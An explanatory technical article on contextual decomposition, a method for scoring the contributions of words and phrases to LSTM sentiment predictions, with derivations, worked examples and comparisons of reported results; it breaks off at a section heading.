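# Contextual decomposition for LSTM explanations and how well it identifies important words

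## What problem was contextual decomposition meant to solve?

Contextual decomposition (CD) is a method for explaining single predictions of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced it in *Beyond Word Importance*, when LSTMs were a standard component of language software. The user picks a word or phrase from a text that a trained LSTM has classified, and CD returns a number meant to measure that word or phrase's own contribution to the result. CD works without changes to the network. Murdoch and colleagues tested it on sentiment classification, where the LSTM reads a review and outputs the probability that it is positive, and most later comparisons have used the same task.

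### How an LSTM turns words into a prediction

A network computes with numbers, so each word first becomes a vector, its word embedding. This is a list of real numbers (300 of them in the models of Murdoch and colleagues) in which words of similar use tend to have similar values. A text of $T$ words is then a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The LSTM keeps two further vectors as it moves along: the cell state $c_t$, which is its memory after word $t$, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is the part of that memory available to the next step and to the output. Both start at zero. Six equations update them at every word:

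$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

The fifth equation uses three of these vectors to update the cell state:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The sixth computes the new hidden state from the updated cell state:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

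The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the bias vectors $b$ are learned during training and stay fixed afterwards. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

The first three equations give the gates. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each coordinate of the old memory is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory. The fifth equation adds this new content to what is kept of the old memory. The output gate $o_t$ then sets how much of the memory, after a tanh, passes into the hidden state.

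After the last word, the network multiplies $h_T$ by a final weight matrix $W$ with one row per class. The product $W_j h_T$ is the score of class $j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(W_j h_T)}{\sum_k \exp(W_k h_T)}$$

This last step is easy to explain because the class score is linear in $h_T$, so splitting $h_T$ into a sum of two vectors also splits the score into a sum of two numbers. The earlier steps are harder because every gate depends on $h_{t-1}$, and hence on all the words so far, and the gates multiply other values in the network. When the LSTM reads "good" after "not", the embedding of "good" is unchanged, but $h_{t-1}$ depends on "not", so the gates and the candidate content are different. This lets an LSTM make a word's effect depend on its context, but it also means that nobody can read a word's contribution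 off the weights.

### Attribution methods and faithfulness

An attribution method scores how important each part of the input is to one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution for a network $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to a baseline input $x'$. The baseline represents the absence of information; for text it could be a vector of zeros. With word embeddings, each $x_i$ is one coordinate of a word's embedding, and most methods add up the attributions of a word's coordinates to get a score for the word.

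People can find such scores convincing because they look plausible, even when they are not faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argued that no explanation short of the whole model can be completely faithful. They asked for local fidelity instead, meaning that the explanation must match how the model behaves on inputs close to the one being explained. In one of their examples, a classifier separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy, but it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". An explanation that highlighted religious vocabulary would have seemed more plausible to a reader but been less faithful to the model.

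Six kinds of attribution method recur in the comparisons with CD.

Leave-one-out, or occlusion, removes a word and measures how much the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scores each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Other versions replace the word's embedding with zeros and use the difference in the class score or probability. These choices can change the ranking of the words.

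Gradient×Input scores a word by the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding (how fast the output changes as each coordinate changes). For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the feature value, which practitioners already inspect. The method fails where the function is flat. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is also zero.

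Integrated gradients, their remedy, average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiply by the distance travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons below in proportion to their input to it. For LSTMs, LRP needs an extra rule to handle the multiplication of a signal by a gate. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared several such rules, including one that assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

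LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, deletes random subsets of the words, runs the classifier on each shortened text, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to texts closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the word scores.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. If words are added one at a time to an empty text, the Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over all possible orders. Computing this exactly takes a number of model runs that grows exponentially with the length of the text, so practical methods approximate it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates the values with a weighted linear regression on subsets of the input. Sampling methods instead estimate the average from a random sample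 of orders.

### What one number per word leaves out

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME, LRP and the Shapley methods share one form. Each describes the prediction by

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the word's score. The formula has no term for two words together.

Suppose a model's score for the positive class is 0 for an empty text, +2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −2 for "not good". The separate scores of the two words add up to +1, so their combination contributes −3. Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −2 − (−1) = −1 and "not" a score of −2 − 2 = −4, because it counts the full −3 in both scores. Shapley values split the −3 evenly and give +0.5 and −2.5. Both calculations are correct, but a simpler model that always adds +0.5 for "good" and −2.5 for "not" would receive the same Shapley values.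 A reader who sees only those two values therefore cannot tell whether the model handles negation or just adds up word weights.

Murdoch and colleagues based their argument on a phrase from a Yelp review, "used to be my favorite". The phrase is negative, but "favorite" alone is strongly positive, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile in a logistic regression on the same task. Gradient×Input, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and an earlier LSTM-specific method all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. This can happen when a word's score includes the effect of its context, as with the −1 for "good" in the calculation above.

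Arras and colleagues averaged LRP scores over 213 two-word phrases such as "not good". For the negative class, the negation averaged 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. LRP therefore still treated the positive word as positive, but a model without any grasp of negation could have produced the same two scores. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) make the general point that the most important unit in "the movie is fascinating" is the word "fascinating", but in "the movie is not fascinating" it is the span "not fascinating".

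Existing methods lacked a way to score an arbitrary phrase without the influence of the surrounding words. Such a score would also make it possible to isolate the interaction between words, for example by subtracting the scores of "not" and "good" from the score of "not good". Leave-one-out can do something similar by erasing a whole span, and Murdoch and colleagues acknowledged it as the only competing method that could produce interaction scores.

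### The cell decomposition of 2017

CD had a direct ancestor, the "earlier LSTM-specific method" in the Yelp example. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, noticed that the final hidden state is a sum of steps. Because $c_0 = 0$, the class score telescopes:

$$W_k h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} W_k\big(o_T \odot [\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})]\big)$$

Each bracket is the change in the memory at word $j$, so each term can count as that word's contribution. (Murdoch and Szlam wrote the same thing with exponentials, as a product of one factor per word.)

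This first version ignores what happens later. A word may write something into memory that the forget gates then erase, and it still gets the credit; in practice Murdoch and Szlam saw many false positives. They corrected for this by unrolling the memory equation into

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_{j,T}, \qquad e_{j,T} = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

so that $e_{j,T}$ is what remains of word $j$'s entry after all later forgetting. The corrected score replaces $c_j$ in the telescoping sum with the partial sum $e_{1,T} + \dots + e_{j,T}$.

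To test the scores, they searched for phrases whose words consistently scored high for one class, then built a crude classifier that looks for these phrases in order of strength and returns the class of the first match. On Yelp reviews it reached 86.5% accuracy, against 95.3% for the LSTM itself and 65.0% for a similar classifier built from gradient scores. On the shorter texts of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the forget-gate correction did not improve accuracy, which was 76.2% with it and 77.4% without. The word scores evidently held enough information about the network for the classifier to imitate much of its behaviour.

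These were still word scores, however, and a phrase's score was only the product of its words' factors. A deeper problem with the formula is that both $i_j$ and $g_j$ depend on $h_{j-1}$, so the term credited to "favorite" already includes the effect of "used to be" on the gates. CD also uses an exact sum, but at every step it splits the state into a relevant part, credited to the chosen phrase alone, and an irrelevant part for everything else, including interactions.

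### The data, and the disagreement

Most of the evidence about CD comes from three collections of reviews.

| Dataset | Labels | Training / development / test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), two classes | positive or negative | 6,920 / 872 / 1,821 |
| SST, five classes | very negative to very positive | 8,544 / 1,101 / 2,210 |
| Yelp polarity | negative (1–2 stars) or positive (4–5 stars) | 560,000 / none / 38,000 |
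| IMDB | positive or negative | 25,000 / none / 25,000 |

SST consists of short movie reviews, from 2 to 52 words long in the two-class version. It has sentiment labels for the phrases inside each sentence as well as for the whole sentence, so researchers can compare a phrase's score with a human judgement of that phrase. Yelp reviews average about 160 words, and Murdoch and colleagues computed explanations only for a random subset of reviews with at most 40 words, to save computation. Later studies used IMDB, another set of movie reviews.

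For single words, Murdoch and colleagues compared each method's scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simpler model that ignores word order, and reported that CD was competitive with the best alternatives. Two years later, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) used a different test in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*. They deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the LSTM's confidence fell on the damaged sentences. They reported "the worst performance of CD in identifying important words", although KernelSHAP did worse than CD on SST in their results.

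## How does the method split a hidden state into two parts?

To score a phrase $x_q, \dots, x_r$, which may be a single word, CD writes the LSTM's hidden state and cell state after every word as

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

where $\beta_t$ and $\beta^c_t$ are the relevant parts and $\gamma_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$ the irrelevant parts. All four vectors start at zero. Each is as long as the hidden state, which has 168 coordinates in the SST model of Murdoch and colleagues.

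After the last word, the class scores are $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, and the CD score of the phrase for class $j$ is $W_j\beta_T$. For two classes $j$ and $k$, the softmax turns this sum into a product of odds:

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = \exp\big((W_j - W_k)\beta_T\big) \cdot \exp\big((W_j - W_k)\gamma_T\big)$$

A phrase whose score for "positive" is 0.7 higher than its score for "negative" doubles the odds of a positive prediction. Murdoch and colleagues recommend reading CD scores this way, like coefficients in a logistic regression.

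Requiring the two parts to add up to $h_t$ is a weak constraint, since a method could satisfy it by putting the whole hidden state into $\gamma_t$ and giving every phrase a score of zero. What CD measures therefore depends on the rules that carry the two parts from one word to the next. Matrix multiplication needs no special rule, because $V(\beta + \gamma) = V\beta + V\gamma$. The activation functions (sigmoid and tanh) and the multiplication by gates are harder to split.

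### Writing a gate as a sum

Once $h_{t-1}$ has two parts, four terms meet inside the input gate:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i\beta_{t-1} + V_i\gamma_{t-1} + b_i)$$

CD needs to write the gate's value as a sum of four contributions, one for each term:

$$i_t = i^{\text{word}}_t + i^{\text{rel}}_t + i^{\text{irr}}_t + i^{\text{bias}}_t$$

In this linearisation step, the current word contributes $i^{\text{word}}_t = L_\sigma(W_i x_t)$, the relevant part contributes $i^{\text{rel}}_t = L_\sigma(V_i\beta_{t-1})$, the irrelevant part contributes $i^{\text{irr}}_t = L_\sigma(V_i\gamma_{t-1})$, and the bias contributes $i^{\text{bias}}_t = L_\sigma(b_i)$. The notation $L_\sigma$ is a little misleading, since $L_\sigma(V_i\beta_{t-1})$ also depends on the other three terms.

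One way to get such a sum is to add the terms one at a time and record how much the function changes each time. Suppose the phrase adds 2 to the input of a tanh and the context adds −1, so the output is $\tanh(1) = 0.762$. If the phrase's term comes first, the output rises from 0 to 0.964, and the context's term then lowers it by 0.202. If the context's term comes first, the output falls from 0 to −0.762, and the phrase's term then raises it by 1.523. The changes sum to 0.762 in either order, but the phrase is credited with 0.964 in the first and 1.523 in the second.

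The cell decomposition of 2017 could use the order of the words in the text. The terms inside a gate have no natural order, so CD takes the average over all of them. For $N$ terms $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the contribution of $y_k$ is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\left[\tanh\Big(y_k + \sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big)\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orderings and $P_\pi(k)$ is the set of terms that come before $y_k$ in the ordering $\pi$. The changes in each ordering add up to the function's value, so their average does too. With two terms the formula becomes

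$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(y_1) + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]\big)$$

In the example, the phrase gets 1.244 and the context −0.482. A contribution can thus be larger than 1, although tanh itself never is.

This average is a Shapley value in which the players are the terms inside one activation function, and the payoff of a set of terms is the function applied to their sum. For a single tanh with all orderings included, the value is exact, and it is quick to compute because four terms have only 24 orderings. Murdoch and colleagues describe the linearisation as an approximation to Shapley values. The approximation comes from chaining many of these calculations through the network and from using a different rule for multiplications, so a word's CD score is not its Shapley value in the whole text.

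Murdoch and colleagues made one change to the average because they found it brought "improvements" in practice, though they give no figures. When one of the terms is a bias, they use only the orderings in which the bias comes first. The bias then gets $\tanh(b)$, and the other terms share the rest. Suppose the bias is 2 and the only other term is 1, from a word, so that the function's value is $\tanh(3) = 0.995$. Averaging over both orders would give the word 0.396, but with the bias first it gets only 0.031, because tanh is already almost flat at 2. The rule is also defensible in principle, because the bias is the same for every text and so can be treated as the starting point from which the words move the gate.

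The sigmoid works the same way, except that $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 rather than 0. The contributions of the other terms add up to $i_t - \sigma(b_i)$, so the bias must contribute all of $\sigma(b_i)$ for the sum to equal $i_t$. A bias of zero therefore contributes 0.5, a half-open gate that doesn't come from any word. This is important later because it lets a word's content into memory without depending on any other word.

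### Which products count as the phrase's own

The memory update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ contains two products. After linearisation, each becomes a product of sums, and CD multiplies it out. In the forget product, four contributions to the gate, labelled in the same way, meet the two parts of the old memory:

$$f_t \odot c_{t-1} = \big[f^{\text{word}}_t + f^{\text{rel}}_t + f^{\text{irr}}_t + f^{\text{bias}}_t\big] \odot \big[\beta^c_{t-1} + \gamma^c_{t-1}\big]$$

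This gives eight products. While the network is reading the phrase ($q \le t \le r$), CD groups them as

$$\beta^f_t = \big[f^{\text{word}}_t + f^{\text{rel}}_t + f^{\text{bias}}_t\big] \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$
$$\gamma^f_t = f^{\text{irr}}_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1}$$

The relevant part keeps only the old memory that came from the phrase, multiplied by the share of the forget gate that comes from the phrase or the bias. If the phrase makes the network forget information from earlier words, that effect goes into $\gamma^f_t$, because it also involves those words.

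Each factor in the input product $i_t \odot g_t$ has four contributions, so multiplying them out gives sixteen products. The table shows which part each product goes to. "Inside" and "outside" refer to whether the current word belongs to the phrase.

| Input gate (rows), candidate content (columns) | Current word $W_g x_t$ | Relevant part $V_g\beta_{t-1}$ | Irrelevant part $V_g\gamma_{t-1}$ | Bias $b_g$ |
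|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current word $W_i x_t$ | β inside, γ outside | β inside, γ outside | γ | β inside, γ outside |
| Relevant part $V_i\beta_{t-1}$ | β inside, γ outside | β | γ | β |
| Irrelevant part $V_i\gamma_{t-1}$ | γ | γ | γ | γ |
| Bias $b_i$ | β inside, γ outside | β | γ | γ |

Inside the phrase, eight of the sixteen products go to the relevant part, compared with three outside it. Any product with a factor from a word outside the phrase goes to the irrelevant part. Murdoch and colleagues interpret the cross-terms between the phrase and its context as interactions.

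CD counts the product of a bias and a term from the phrase as part of the phrase's contribution, since no other word is involved. It puts the product of the two biases in $\gamma$ at every step, because that product contains nothing from the phrase.

The phrase's relevant part keeps changing after the phrase ends. It still passes through the forget gate and the recurrent weights $V$, so the phrase can affect later gates and candidate content. The method assigns the products of those effects with later words to $\gamma$.

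### From the memory back to the hidden state

Adding the results of the two products gives $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$. The last step of the update is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. Here CD uses the two-term linearisation, and the relevant part of the hidden state is

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta^c_t) + \tanh(c_t) - \tanh(\gamma^c_t)\big]$$

The bracket, with its factor of one half, can also be written as

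$$\tanh(\beta^c_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(\beta^c_t) - \tanh(\gamma^c_t)\big]$$

The first term is what the phrase's memory would produce alone. The second is half of the interaction between the two parts inside the tanh. CD assigns interactions that come from a multiplication entirely to the irrelevant part, but it splits those that come from the curvature of an activation function equally between the two parts. This equal split lets the surrounding words change a phrase's score, which does not fit the description of $\beta$ as the contribution of the phrase alone.

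The method multiplies each part by the full output gate $o_t$. Murdoch and colleagues note that they could have split this gate like the forget gate, but found that this did not improve their results. As with the bias order, they chose the rule for its performance but give no figures.

### The complete recursion

The grouping of the products looks complicated, but it reduces to a few lines. Let $u_t$ be 1 when the current word is in the phrase and 0 when it is not. For the forget gate, collect the contributions that can count for the phrase:

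$$A^f_t = u_t f^{\text{word}}_t + f^{\text{rel}}_t + f^{\text{bias}}_t$$

Define $A^i_t$ in the same way for the input gate, and $A^g_t$ for the candidate content, with $L_{\tanh}$ in place of $L_\sigma$. Then, inside and outside the phrase alike,

$$\beta^c_t = A^f_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + A^i_t \odot A^g_t - L_\sigma(b_i) \odot L_{\tanh}(b_g)$$
$$\gamma^c_t = c_t - \beta^c_t$$

and the formula above gives $\beta_t$, with $\gamma_t = h_t - \beta_t$. The subtraction removes the product of the two biases.

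The appendix of the 2018 paper writes out every product, but its formula for $\gamma^f_t$ contains a misprint. The current word's term has the condition "$t > q, t < r$", which holds only for words strictly inside the phrase. This would count the term twice for those words, once in each part, and omit it for words outside the phrase, so the two parts would no longer add up to the memory. The condition must be $t < q$ or $t > r$, which matches the description of the outside of the phrase in the sentence before the formula.

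*Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (Murdoch, 2019), the doctoral thesis that reprints the derivation, repeats the misprint and adds some new errors. The forget gate's term for the current word has the matrix $V_f$ where it should have $W_f$, and the product of $L_\sigma(V_i\beta_{t-1})$ and $L_{\tanh}(W_g x_t)$ is missing. In the two-term formula, the thesis subtracts $\tanh(y_1)$ where it should subtract $\tanh(y_2)$. As printed, the formula gives each part half of $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$, whatever the phrase is. A programmer who checks that $\beta_t + \gamma_t = h_t$ would catch the other errors but not this one, because the two halves still add up to the correct total.

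Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, restate CD in a slightly different form. They keep three quantities in each gate: $\beta$ for the phrase, $\gamma$ for everything outside it and $\zeta$ for the bias. Their rule for an activation function is

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta + \gamma + \zeta) - \sigma(\gamma + \zeta)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta + \zeta) - \sigma(\zeta)\big]$$

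The bias again comes first. Their rule for products also matches the table above. A product counts toward the phrase if one factor comes from the phrase and the other comes from either the phrase or a bias.

The two versions are not quite the same, however. In the 2018 derivation, the current word and the relevant part of the previous hidden state enter the average as separate terms. With a single $\beta$ for the phrase, they enter as one. Suppose each contributes 1 to a tanh, the context contributes −1 and the bias is zero. With separate terms, the phrase's contributions add up to 1.337. With one merged term of 2, the phrase gets 1.244, as in the earlier example. Both are exact splits of the same 0.762, and nothing in the derivation makes one of them more correct. Two implementations of CD can therefore produce somewhat different scores for the same network. (Larger changes came with a later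 extension to other kinds of network, which replaced the rules for activation functions and biases.)

Each pass of the recursion through the text scores one phrase for all classes at once, so scoring every word of a 40-word review takes 40 passes. Gradient×Input needs one forward and one backward pass to score all the words for one class. Leave-one-out needs about as many passes as CD, but its passes are simpler. Scoring every unbroken phrase in the same review would take 820 CD passes. Since $\beta$ stays at zero until the phrase begins, storing the ordinary LSTM states and starting each pass at the phrase's first word can save some work.

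### "Not good", worked by hand

An LSTM with a single hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, all its biases are zero, and the candidate input $W_g x_t$ is −0.5 for "not" and 1 for "good". The only other nonzero weight in the LSTM is $V_i = 4$, which connects the previous hidden state to the input gate. Every gate therefore equals $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, except the input gate at the second word, which equals $\sigma(4h_1)$. The output weight is 1, so the class score is $h_2$.

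The network reads "not" first:

$$c_1 = 0.5 \times \tanh(-0.5) = -0.231, \qquad h_1 = 0.5 \times \tanh(-0.231) = -0.114$$

The negative hidden state partly closes the next input gate, to $i_2 = \sigma(4h_1) = 0.388$. The candidate content for "good" is $\tanh(1) = 0.762$, so

$$c_2 = 0.5 \times (-0.231) + 0.388 \times 0.762 = 0.180, \qquad h_2 = 0.5 \times \tanh(0.180) = 0.089$$

"Not" affected the result by leaving a negative amount in the memory and by reducing the amount of "good" that entered.

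To score "good", CD first linearises the second input gate. The bias contributes 0.5 and the irrelevant part, which comes from "not", contributes −0.112. The input product then has two pieces:

$$i_2 g_2 = (0.5 - 0.112) \times 0.762 = 0.381 - 0.085$$

The 0.381 comes from a bias and the chosen word, so it goes to $\beta^c_2$. The −0.085 is a cross-term between "not" and "good" and goes to $\gamma^c_2$, together with the −0.116 that remains of the old memory. The final step gives

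$$\beta_2 = 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(0.381) + \tanh(0.180) - \tanh(-0.201)\big] = 0.185$$

When the phrase is just "not", its relevant memory after the second step is the remaining −0.116. All of $i_2 g_2 = 0.296$ goes to the irrelevant part because "good" is outside the phrase, and the score for "not" is −0.056. When the phrase is "not good", it includes every word and the biases are zero, so the relevant part is the whole output.

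| Chosen phrase | Relevant memory $\beta^c_2$ | Irrelevant memory $\gamma^c_2$ | CD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.381 | −0.201 | 0.185 |
| "not" | −0.116 | 0.296 | −0.056 |
| "not good" | 0.180 | 0 | 0.089 |

The interaction score is the phrase's score minus the scores of its two parts:

$$0.089 - 0.185 - (-0.056) = -0.040$$

It is negative, as expected for a negation, and comes mainly from the cross-term in the memory. That term was −0.085, which the output gate halves to about −0.042. The linearisation of the last tanh accounts for the small remaining difference.

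The example also shows the effect of sharing interactions inside an activation function. CD gives "good" 0.185, slightly more than the 0.182 the network outputs when it reads a vector of zeros in place of "not". The difference is tiny because tanh is nearly linear at values this close to zero. It can be much larger where the function saturates (becomes almost flat).

### What the bias and output-gate rules do to the scores

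When the biases are zero, CD attributes the whole output to a phrase that covers the whole text. This no longer holds when the biases are not zero. For example, if a text consists only of "good" and the candidate content has a bias of 0.2, the output is 0.197, but CD gives the word a score of 0.151. The other 0.046 goes to the irrelevant part, even though the text has no other words for "good" to interact with.

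Because the method lets biases assist the phrase, whatever a forget gate keeps of the phrase because of its bias counts toward the phrase's score. For example, suppose that in "good food" the word "food" adds no content to the memory, and the forget gate has a bias of 2 instead of 0. The gate's value is then 0.881, and the CD score for "good" is 0.162, equal to the output.

Now suppose the bias is replaced by an extra coordinate in every word's embedding, which is always 1 and has a weight of 2 into the forget gate. The new network produces the same output as the old one for every text. But CD now attributes much of the gate's opening to the word "food", so the product of that part with the memory of "good" becomes a cross-term, and the score of "good" drops to 0.092. The CD score thus depends on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes. Trained networks will rarely come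 in such pairs, but the same problem arises whenever training could store a tendency either in a bias or in the word embeddings.

Because CD does not divide the output gate, a word's score includes the context's influence on that gate. If the weight of 4 in the "not good" example is moved from the input gate to the output gate, "not" reduces the second output gate to 0.388, and CD gives "good" a score of 0.143. With the output gate at 0.5, the same memory would have given 0.184. In the original network, "not" influenced the input gate instead, and that influence was a cross-term that went to $\gamma$. Leaving the output gate whole may have done no harm on Murdoch and colleagues' data, but it means that CD removes only some of the context's influence.

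### Credit that belongs to no single word

The cross-term −0.085 is the product of −0.112, which comes from "not", and 0.762, which comes from "good". If either factor were zero, the product would vanish. It is hard to see on what grounds one of the words could claim all of it, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they deal with this. The small network makes the comparison easy. (Leave-one-out and the Shapley values here replace a missing word with zeros.)

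| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | Where the effect of "not" on the gate goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.093 | 0.147 | 0.054 | to both words in full |
| Shapley values | −0.075 | 0.164 | 0.089 | half to each word |
| Cell decomposition (2017) | −0.058 | 0.147 | 0.089 | to "good" |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | −0.057 | 0.146 | 0.089 | to "good" |
| CD | −0.056 | 0.185 | 0.129 | to neither word |

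Three of the methods divide the output of 0.089 between the words. CD's two word scores add up to 0.129 because they leave out the interaction of −0.040, which a reader can see only by also scoring the phrase "not good". CD scores for single words therefore don't divide up the output, as integrated gradients or Shapley values do.

Jin and colleagues count this as an advantage. They call it non-additivity and list it as one of two properties a phrase score should have to show how words combine. If phrase scores were just sums of word scores, every interaction score would be zero.

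The same property can be a disadvantage for someone who wants to rank single words. Suppose the small network reads "good but". "But" adds no content of its own, and its input of −10 to the forget gate closes the gate almost completely. The LSTM therefore discards nearly everything that came before, which leaves both the memory and the output close to zero.

CD nevertheless gives "good" a score of 0.094. The bias contributes 0.5 to the forget gate, and this alone preserves half of the relevant memory. "But" contributes −0.5 to the gate, and multiplying this by the memory of "good" gives a cross-term. CD assigns the cross-term to the irrelevant part, which therefore receives an equal negative amount that cancels the relevant one. "But" scores exactly zero because, when it is the chosen word, there is no relevant memory for it to act on.

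Leave-one-out gives the opposite result. Replacing "good" with zeros changes almost nothing because the network had already discarded it, so "good" scores about 0. Replacing "but" with zeros raises the output from about 0 to 0.094, so "but" scores about −0.094. The corrected cell decomposition, which tracks a word's content through all later forget gates, gives both words a score of about 0.

These answers are compatible because they address different questions. The CD score of "good" matches what the network would output if "but" had no effect, so it is a reasonable measure of what "good" contributes on its own, but a poor measure of how much this particular prediction depends on the word. Words that act mainly on other words, such as negations, intensifiers and conjunctions, are most likely to rank too low in a list of single-word CD scores, because so much of their effect is in the cross-terms.

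The interaction score recovers that effect if the user knows which words to combine. For negations, Murdoch and colleagues use the negation and the phrase it negates as the two parts. In "isn't a bad film", this measures the interaction between "isn't" and "a bad film". The score of "a bad film" includes any interaction between "bad" and "film", so subtracting that score removes it. For "good but", the interaction score is −0.094, which is the whole effect of "but" on the prediction.

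## What did the original experiments show?

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on single words and then on phrases. Their SST LSTM classified 87.2% of the sentences correctly, and their Yelp LSTM had an error rate of 4.6%. They also trained a logistic regression on each dataset as a reference. The SST regression sums the embeddings of a sentence's words and applies one linear layer, so a word's coefficient is the same in every sentence. Its accuracy was 83.2%. The Yelp regression uses n-grams (short word sequences) as features and had an error rate of 5.7%.

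Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition (CD) with Gradient×Input, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and the 2017 cell decomposition method. For integrated gradients, they consulted the method's inventors, used a sequence of full stops as the baseline text, and divided the scores in each review by their standard deviation. They still had to exclude about 6% of the Yelp samples because of numerical problems. For every method except CD and leave-one-out, they scored a phrase by adding up its words' scores.

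### Single words

Murdoch and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and the logistic regression coefficients for the words in the validation set. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
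| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition (2017) | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.375 | 0.336 |

CD came first on SST, slightly ahead of integrated gradients. On Yelp it came second to the earlier method it was based on, so even in the original paper CD was not always the best method for single words. Murdoch and colleagues claimed only that it was "very competitive" there, which is fair. They gave no margins of error, so it is hard to say whether gaps as small as 0.03 or 0.04 are meaningful.

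Some of the larger gaps may be due to scale. Murdoch and colleagues took the gradient of the output probability $p$. If $s$ is the difference between the two class scores, then $p = \sigma(s)$ and

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so a word with the same influence on $s$ gets a score about 25 times smaller when $p$ is 0.99. Pooling words from many reviews can then give a low correlation even if the method ranks the words within each review well. CD scores avoid this factor because they come from the class scores, before the softmax. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove much of the factor's effect, but Murdoch and colleagues mention that step only for integrated gradients.

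Jin and colleagues later repeated the word test on their own LSTMs. They added a third task, TACRED, in which the model identifies the relation between two people or things named in a sentence (such as being siblings). For SST, they also correlated phrase scores with human sentiment labels for the phrases, which they had kept out of the training data. One of their baselines, "direct feed", gives the network only the chosen word or phrase and uses the output as its score. Another, GradSHAP, combines integrated gradients with Shapley values.

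| Method | SST words | SST phrases | Yelp words | TACRED words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.745 | 0.651 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.694 | 0.576 |
| Direct feed | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.791 | 0.577 |
| GradSHAP | 0.702 | 0.540 | 0.739 | 0.665 |

In the later study, CD lost the large lead over leave-one-out that it had on SST in 2018, although it stayed ahead on Yelp. The two studies used different networks, linear models and details of each method, and how the methods rank evidently depends on such choices.

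### Phrases that oppose their surroundings

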